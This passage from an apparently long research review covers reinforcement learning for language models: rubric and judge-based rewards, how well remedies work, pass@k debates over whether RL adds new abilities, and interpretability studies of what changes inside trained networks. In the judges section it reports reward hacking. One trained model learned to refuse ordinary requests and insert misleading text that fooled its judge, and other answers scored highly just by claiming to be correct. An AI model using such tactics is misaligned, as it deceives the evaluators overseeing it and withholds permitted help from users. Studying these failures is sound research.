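Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was shown the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it was not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

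The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had included criteria about common pitfalls, but leaving them out made no difference to the HealthBench score, perhaps because the model-written pitfalls were too vague.

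These results don't establish that the trained model was worse for patients. Its score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, kept improving until the end of training. But those criteria also mostly reward content, while a judge without a rubric may penalize long answers too heavily. Doctors could help settle which evaluation to trust by comparing whole answers.

### Remedies and their results

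Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit with Rubric Dropout, which randomly removes 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step and scores all attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, with the peak score in brackets.

| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | Science |
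|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% (31.2%) | 50.4% (67.5%) |
| 30% dropped | 29.2% (30.9%) | 56.8% (69.4%) |
| 50% dropped | 30.1% (31.5%) | 57.4% (69.8%) |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than letting either dropout run continue. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. A second version therefore drops similar criteria together, which works better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, possibly because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

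Early stopping requires finding the peak, and using Claude to find it is expensive because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. It tracked the panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. But it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

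Other remedies change what the judge accepts. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could score highly by claiming to be correct. Its revised judge must quote supporting text for each content criterion it marks as met, which lowered the scores. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training starts, so a team could combine it with dropout.

### Judges that share blind spots

An independent judge can expose a trick that a model uses to raise its training score only if the trick doesn't also fool that judge. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models with small judges that had been taught to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then scoring the results with gpt-oss-120b itself. With judges that didn't reason, the training score rose to nearly the maximum of 9, while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a drift penalty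 or rubrics from gpt-oss-120b.

Both scores rose with judges that reasoned, but when the researchers read 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add misleading text that led the judge to give high scores. The judge gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores when warned about this tactic. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard-V2, where the Llama model won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1.

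The small judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and may have learned its weaknesses as well as its standards. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained without that reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well on ordinary answers (85.1 against 85.9), but models trained with this judge didn't get high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once training pushes a model to exploit a judge's mistakes.

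A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it in 1 of 1,000 cases when their errors are independent, but in 1 of 10 when they miss it for the same reason. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on individual criteria and found that it agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another, but they don't rule out weaknesses that the panel shares with the training judges.

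A fall in an outside judge's score is more informative than a rise. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the judge would shift the whole curve but wouldn't make it fall while the training score rises. A judge whose errors change as the answers change could still produce such a fall. A rise may mean better answers or a trick that works on both the training judge and the outside judge. For stories, blind human ratings such as those for SpyRL can help distinguish the two. For medical advice or a research report, the raters would also need the expertise to notice a confident mistake.

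## What tests of released models show training added

Research groups have released many models trained with reinforcement learning, and the models from before that training are usually available too. Anyone can therefore compare the two versions on the same problems. Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons show that training added new abilities or only sharpened existing ones.

### Where the curves cross

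Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions by pass@k, with k as high as 1,024. They count a problem as within a model's ability if the model solves it at least once in k attempts. If training taught something new, the trained model should therefore solve more problems than its base model, even when both get hundreds of attempts.

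The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, along with versions that another team had trained with GRPO. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images gave similar results.

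Two invented problems show how this can happen.

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training nearly doubles pass@1, but from the fifth attempt onwards the base model is more likely to have solved a given problem.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems the trained model solved. It gave the trained model's answers a high probability too, although Yue and colleagues tested this on only two problems.

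Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. A Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, rather than by reinforcement learning, beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model, while learning from a stronger model can extend them. They left open whether longer training, better exploration or tasks with many turns would change this.

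### Which crossings are real

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossings could be due to chance. Values of pass@k at neighbouring k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead used an error band that covers the whole curve, and required a trained model to be clearly ahead at one k and clearly behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine released models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine.

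The token limit alone can change the result. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, a crossing that could be due to chance at 16,000, and a clear one at 32,000. At the lowest limit, the base model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its attempts and DeepScaleR in 12.2%. These attempts count as wrong, so a low limit understates what the base model can do.

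Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss within 128. In a separate experiment, all four GRPO runs from a small Qwen maths model fell behind that model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a fine-tuned version stayed ahead of it throughout.

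The losses came from few problems. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Trained models failed in every attempt on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved, usually because they had settled on one wrong answer. Hard problems got easier on average, so a crossing doesn't mean that training made models worse at hard problems in general.

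*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, any rise in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed list of strategies and that training changes only how often it uses each one. Suppose only strategy A solves three problems and only strategy B solves a fourth. A model that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training raises A's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 70%, but success on the fourth problem falls from 50% to 10%. With eight attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 99.6% to 89%.

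The theorem requires every strategy to be the only way, or by far the best way, to solve some problem. If one strategy works on almost every problem, the model can shift towards it without losing anything. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, which rules out the disputed possibility that training improves a strategy or invents one.

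### Longer training and combined skills

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not been trained for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps and reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* reports that a second version continued to 3,000 steps, using 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. Its training periodically reset the reference model used for the drift penalty, so the penalty didn't keep pulling the model back to its starting point.

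ProRL was one of the two small models that lost coverage in Yang's test on competition mathematics. That loss doesn't refute the project's claim, because a model can become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others, and Yang's test included no puzzles or programming problems.

Invented tasks give clearer evidence, because the researchers know which skills the model starts with. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names. They taught each function separately to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning. One function removes repeated neighbouring characters, and another puts each character in angle quotes. Applying them to "aab" in that order gives «a»«b». The reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because no two neighbouring characters match once the quotes are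 in place.

The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on single functions or on pairs, and tested it on functions not used in this stage. Training on single functions barely helped with longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

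On chains of five functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On the easy problems, its lead shrank with more attempts, as in the curves from Yue and colleagues. A benchmark made up mostly of problems the base model can already solve could therefore hide a new skill.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, even though reinforcement learning had used only text functions. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that hadn't first learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

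In other experiments, reinforcement learning added less. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) trained a model on two separate operations, and it scored 0% on their combination before and after GRPO. A few combined examples in pretraining were enough for GRPO to raise that score.

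The starting success rate may explain the disagreement. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on single functions already solved some pairs, though fewer than a quarter, so training on pairs had successes to reinforce. Training has nothing to reinforce when a model scores 0%, and the model in *Select and Improve* probably had very few successes because its reinforcement learning began with chains of three.

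What a model learns also depends on the choice of training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that the models mostly failed to combine them, much as Yuan and colleagues found with single functions. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding problems joined in pairs to the training set raised accuracy on problems joined in threes from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

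Models learn new combinations more easily than new kinds of behaviour. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that, on programming tasks that simulate moving objects, success on unseen combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%, but stayed near zero on tasks with qualitatively new behaviour, such as perfectly repeating paths. Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model trained on Countdown could solve larger puzzles and use unfamiliar solution structures, but remained weak on some lopsided structures.

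In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time, then rewarded only correct final answers. The network first got better at the single steps, then developed a new procedure in which it merged several steps into one larger valid step. They repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 attempts before training.

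Outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit, so the gains may come from that guidance rather than from reinforcement learning.

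### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* compares twenty released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Each model made eight attempts at every problem in two physics sets and two mathematics sets, under several token limits.

The study divides the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the tokens run out. Reliability is the gain from being right more often in finished attempts. Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction is needed because either model can miss a problem eight times by bad luck.

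Suppose there are 100 problems. On 20 of them, the starting model finishes every attempt and is always wrong, while the trained model is right 10% of the time. On the other 80, the starting model finishes half its attempts and gets 60% of those right. The trained model finishes 75% and gets 80% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 24% to 50%, a gain of 26 points:

- Finishing adds 0.80 × (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.80, or 16 points.
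- Reliability adds 0.80 × 0.50 × (0.80 − 0.60), or 8 points.
- The 20 problems that the starting model never solved add 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 points.

Suppose also that the starting model earns 1 point on problems that the trained model always gets wrong. Net reach is then 2 − 1 = 1 point. The study adds the subtracted point to reliability, which rises to 9, so the parts still sum to 26. The split also depends on the order of calculation. If finishing were calculated with the starting model's accuracy of 60%, it would add 12 points instead of 16, and reliability would gain the other 4.

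At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On problems where the trained models had benefited from finishing more often at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Much of an apparent gain in reasoning can therefore come from learning to finish within the token limit, which is still useful to anyone who pays for tokens.

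The results were different at the token limits the developers had used in training, where the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts in sixteen of the twenty comparisons. Reliability rose in all sixteen, by 3.2 points on average, while finishing more attempts added only 0.2. In one of the other four comparisons, the second version of ProRL, the starting model finished 45% of attempts within 8,000 tokens and the trained model finished 99%. The score rose by about 18 points, all from finishing more attempts.

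Net reach was small on every set of problems.

| Problems | Lowest net reach (points) | Highest net reach (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main physics set, 300 problems | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Harder physics set, 671 problems | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recent competition mathematics, 276 problems | −0.2 | 2.1 |

Two models trained with hints or partial solutions had the highest values on the harder physics set. The main physics set was a limited test of reach because it included only problems that another model of a similar type could sometimes solve.

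### The 144 apparent discoveries

The study also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts in each of 121 cases and solved the problem in 87. In 22 of the remaining 34, the difference between the models disappeared when both wrote new answers, and in 9 the answers differed only in form, such as an option letter. That left 3 real cases. Reading the answers in the other 23 cases, which got no extra attempts, added 2 more, for a total of 5 out of 144 (3.5%). Two of the five came from the second version of ProRL.

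A further check tested whether the starting model was missing any reasoning steps. It used a sample of problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. Language models compared a right answer with a wrong one to find the step that made the difference. They found such a step in 26 cases, and in all 26 the starting model had written it in at least one of its attempts. In 17 of these cases, the starting model's wrong attempts stated the step but didn't carry it through.

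This is good evidence that the trained models rarely relied on facts or methods that were entirely new to them, but weaker evidence that they learned no new combinations of skills. The model used by Yuan and colleagues knew every function before it learned to chain them, so a search for single steps it had lacked would have found none there either.

The definition of reach leaves out some possible discoveries. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves any of its eight attempts unfinished, the trained model's gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability instead. Such problems made up about a tenth of the gain for models whose starting points usually finished, and about a third for the others in a repeat of the test. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of these problems that the trained models had solved. Counting these problems as unsolved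 by the starting model would raise the net reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points.

### A small training run on physics

The same study used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on physics for up to sixty updates. The score on hard held-out problems rose from 16% to 26%, again because the model finished more often, and its reliability didn't change.

Other runs tried to supply the right physical set-up for a problem before any algebra, which the model seemed to lack. None clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on held-out problems. With hints in the prompt, the score was about 1 point higher, which could be chance. It was 5 points lower with the teacher's derivations described earlier and 3 points lower when the model practised writing out the set-up. Fine-tuning the model to begin with questions about the set-up left it at its starting score, and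 a reward for good set-ups taught it to exploit the scorer.

Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised success on those problems from 10% to 28%, but didn't help on the others. Each hard problem had an easier twin that needed the same physics. Scores rose 9.6 points more on twins of problems where the model had earned rewards than on other twins, but this difference was no longer clear after adjusting for starting scores. The runs were short, and all but the ordinary one used a single random seed, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

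### Do separate runs improve the same problems?

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter starting models, one a Qwen maths model and the other already trained on R1's outputs. Sixteen runs used reinforcement learning, one of them with spurious rewards, and two used on-policy distillation. Duan studied problems that the starting model solved occasionally, in no more than about 10% of attempts.

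The gains on each problem followed a consistent pattern when averaged over several independent runs. Duan estimates that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with these averages. Individual runs were much less consistent. The pattern shared by all runs explained 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for the R1-trained model and 36% for the Qwen maths model. Sampling noise explained another 5% and 7%, and most of the variation was specific to the run.

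These figures are consistent because averaging eight independent runs shrinks the variation that isn't shared from 64% to 8% of a single run's total. The shared part then makes up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.08), or 82%, of the variation in the average, and the square root of 0.82 is about 0.9.

Which problems improved depended mostly on the starting model. On problems that both models sometimes solved, their average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. The starting success rate poorly predicted which problems would improve, which fits Yang's pair of AIME problems with equal starting rates and opposite results. An earlier trained version of the same starting model was a better predictor, even when it came from a different research group.

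These results suggest that much of what training adds depends on what the starting model can almost do. But Duan left out problems that the starting model never solved, so the agreement between runs doesn't show whether training can teach a model to solve them.

### Why larger runs might differ

*What Outcome RL Buys* tests twenty models, of which eighteen have at most 7 billion parameters and the other two have 14 and 32 billion. Most trained for between a few hundred and a few thousand steps. The number of steps hardly predicted reach, but the runs also differed in their data and algorithms. Four of the five models with 7 billion parameters or more had higher net reach on physics than any smaller model. However, the largest model's net reach on physics fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when the form of the answers was checked more leniently. Neither the result for steps nor the one for model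 size is a sound basis for predicting what a run many times larger would do.

The training data were also narrow. Physics made up at most about 1% of the data for nearly every model whose developers described the mix, so the physics tests mostly measured whether training on mathematics carried over to physics. Many of the starting models had also learned from the written reasoning of R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. They may therefore have already picked up some of what that training added to R1, and a comparison that starts from these smaller models can't detect this.

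Finite sampling also limits these tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight wrong answers in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, and 1,024 wrong answers with a rate as high as 0.3%. A larger k makes it harder for a problem to count as new, and with an extremely large k, even random typing would produce a correct answer to every problem.

The choice of k matters most for long tasks. In the earlier 200-step example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 3.5% chance of solving the task even once in 1,024 attempts. If training raised the reliability of each step to 99%, the model would succeed on 13% of attempts, and a pass@k test would almost certainly record a new ability.

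## What changes inside the network

Tests of outputs show which problems a model solves after training, but not how it solves them. To study how, researchers compare the network's activity, its weights (the stored parameters) and the probabilities it gives each token before and after reinforcement learning.

A full explanation of a trained policy would describe what changed in terms people can understand, and show that the change causes the new behaviour, for example by adding the change to the base model or removing it from the trained one. It would also predict what the model does on new inputs, since two models can behave alike throughout training even if only one of them acts on beliefs about its grader.

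Describing a network's internals without studying how they formed can be misleading. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, gives the example of neurons that respond to a single concept. Researchers found that these neurons, which had seemed to offer a way to understand networks, harmed performance, and later traced them to an early stage of training. The paper adds that most studies of network internals examine a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one moment in training.

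### One dictionary for every checkpoint

At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, x. Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, and approximates each list as a sum of a few of them:

z = TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it most.

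Separate autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 12 at one checkpoint has no connection with feature 12 at the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) ran into this problem when it followed the pretraining of a small model, and an autoencoder trained only on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, pool the activity from the base model and all later checkpoints and train one autoencoder on it for each layer they study. They then freeze the autoencoder and use it to read every checkpoint. The drift of feature f is the change in its average activity a between the start and the end of training:

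Δ_f = a_f(end) − a_f(start)

They applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems. The dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. Most of the change occurred in about ten features. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that became less active responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text.

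The largest feature drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. However, the paper also lists drifts of 0.47 and 0.81 for one layer-27 feature in two GRPO runs, both above that maximum, so the comparison between layers is more informative than the absolute sizes. Runs with four algorithms changed the features in broadly similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.42.

### Does steering recover 80% of the gain?

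To test whether these features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added them to the base model's activity at layer 27 as it generated answers, a technique called steering. They measured both strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if it is inside the tag or box that the training reward required, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the format.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
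|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The paper reports that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training, but doesn't show how it calculated this figure. In its table, steering at the best strength gained 14.2 points and training gained 12.5, which puts the share recovered at 114%. The published error ranges imply that the test had only 120 problems, of which the steered model solved two more than the trained one. A true share of 60% or 200% would also fit these results. The share also depends heavily on the steering strength, and a strength of 5 recovered only a fifth of the gain.

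Most of the gain in strict accuracy comes from formatting. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers in the required format, which gives 0.275 × 0.092 = 0.025 before training and 0.308 × 0.533 = 0.164 after it. Better formatting alone would have raised it to 0.275 × 0.533 = 0.147, accounting for 88% of the rise. In one example, the base model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tag, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included it. Steering in random directions had no comparable effect, so the features seem to control the format. The changes in lenient accuracy are too small to show that steering improved the mathematics.

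Longer training had a larger effect. Du and colleagues resumed training where the short run had levelled off and continued for 2,000 steps without lowering the learning rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the base model, and 98% of answers were in the required format. If this test also had 120 problems, the model solved 13 more than the base model, which suggests a real improvement in mathematics but doesn't show precisely how large it was.

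Adding worked examples to the prompt is another way to estimate what the base model could already do. On GSM8K, they raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. The larger gap on MATH-500 could mean that training added more on hard problems, but the examples may also have held the base model back, since they lowered the trained model's score to 45.0%.

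The researchers also looked for features involved in arithmetic. Removing (ablating) one set of these features from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the base model recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gain from training. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model.

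### Comparison with fine-tuning

A crosscoder extends the autoencoder to several models at once. The models share one list of features, but each has its own decoder, which turns the features back into that model's activity. If d is the decoder's vector for a feature, the score

‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one that only the trained model uses.

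Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used this to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained copies of a 4-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 47,000 maths problems, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model. Fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

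They attribute the contrast solely to the training method, but fine-tuning also used a learning rate 50 times higher and text from another model, and either could produce larger changes. The experiment therefore compares two typical recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

The study also compares each method's most distinctive features, reporting that they stabilized early in fine-tuning but kept being replaced during reinforcement learning. This result is less secure because it comes from a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. The paper warns that features from separate crosscoders may not correspond, and it doesn't explain how it matched them.

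Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind the gains outside mathematics. In each of five question-answering tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and found the features that were more active in the trained model. Fifty features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one met this condition on all five tests. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of these questions, while forcing them to be active let the base models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The features also affected results on two tests that were not used to choose them.

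These percentages are hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the questions. The base model starts at 0% and the trained model at 100%, so any disturbance that changes answers will appear to help the first and harm the second. Random guessing on questions with four options would give the base model 25%. The largest gain, 56% on a science test, is well above that, but several others aren't. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much an arbitrary disturbance changes the scores.

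The method can also miss changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard crosscoder learns to reconstruct activity, so it mainly captures common features that the models share. A rare feature contributes little to the reconstruction even if it has a large effect on behaviour. The paper's version adds a term for the difference between the two models, and it found features that controlled implanted behaviours in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The paper doesn't apply it to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Shi and colleagues may therefore have found few new features after reinforcement learning partly because their crosscoder missed some.

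### Why so few weights seem to change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models' weights before and after training. They found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread over nearly all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated two runs and allowed only those weights to change, they got almost the same models.

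Rounding explains much of this. Most training programs store precise weights but round them to a format called bfloat16 when the model runs. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its rounded value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step moves the weight by about the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.000003 it would take some 26 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value, compared with two at the rate Shi and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

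In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also questioned how the earlier study decided which weights were unchanged. It used a fixed tolerance, although the gaps between bfloat16 numbers depend on their size. With a corrected measure, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

Rounding doesn't explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of about 0.58 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they rotated parts of the network without changing its outputs, the extra overlap disappeared. They conclude that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates. *Sparsity Curse*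 (2026) found that different runs move the weights in different directions. The two findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

None of this measures how much a model learned. By Mukherjee and colleagues' measure, training left 86% of the weights in DeepSeek's R1-Zero unchanged, but the remaining 14% of a 671-billion-parameter model is about 94 billion weights. The pattern of changes may not matter much either, since Thinking Machines' smallest add-on learned as well as full training did.

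### A minority of tokens

The effects of training also look sparse in the text a model writes. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of about a million tokens of reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. At more than half of the positions, the model was almost certain of the next token. At the most uncertain 20%, entropy was above 0.672, about the uncertainty of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

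Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO, updating on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Compared with using all tokens, this raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% at 14 billion, and from 53.7% to 54.2% at 8 billion. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse. The models trained on uncertain tokens also wrote longer answers, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers consider their results with a Llama model less convincing because its scores were low under both methods.

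High entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens matter. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning that most high-entropy tokens don't involve planning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that failed attempts have higher entropy than successful ones and that average entropy doesn't reliably rank models by performance.

Swapping tokens between models gives stronger evidence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by GRPO and DAPO. The next-token probabilities were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for GRPO and 83% for DAPO. The researchers then had one model write an answer, but used the other model's token wherever their probabilities differed greatly. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

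| Model writing the answer | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GRPO | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| GRPO | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

A few dozen token choices were therefore enough to add or remove the whole gain from GRPO. Where the models differed, the trained model's top token was usually among the base model's top three. Some of these positions had low entropy, so DAPO had also changed choices about which the base model was confident.

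This fits the view that training mostly selects among things the base model might have written anyway. But the model may still have learned a lot. Even if each of the 38 choices had only two options, there would be about 275 billion combinations, and the base model rarely finds a good one. The experiment shows where the trained model's decisions matter, but how the model makes them remains unexplained.

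### What these methods miss

The autoencoder in Du and colleagues' study leaves about 52% of the variation in the network's activity unexplained, so the study would miss a change in that part. They also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small models to play tic-tac-toe and found that reinforcement learning changed which concepts dominated the network's activity without adding new ones. But it tested for only seven concepts, and its measurements, like Du and colleagues', would miss anything the network builds temporarily while it reasons, as the paper acknowledges.

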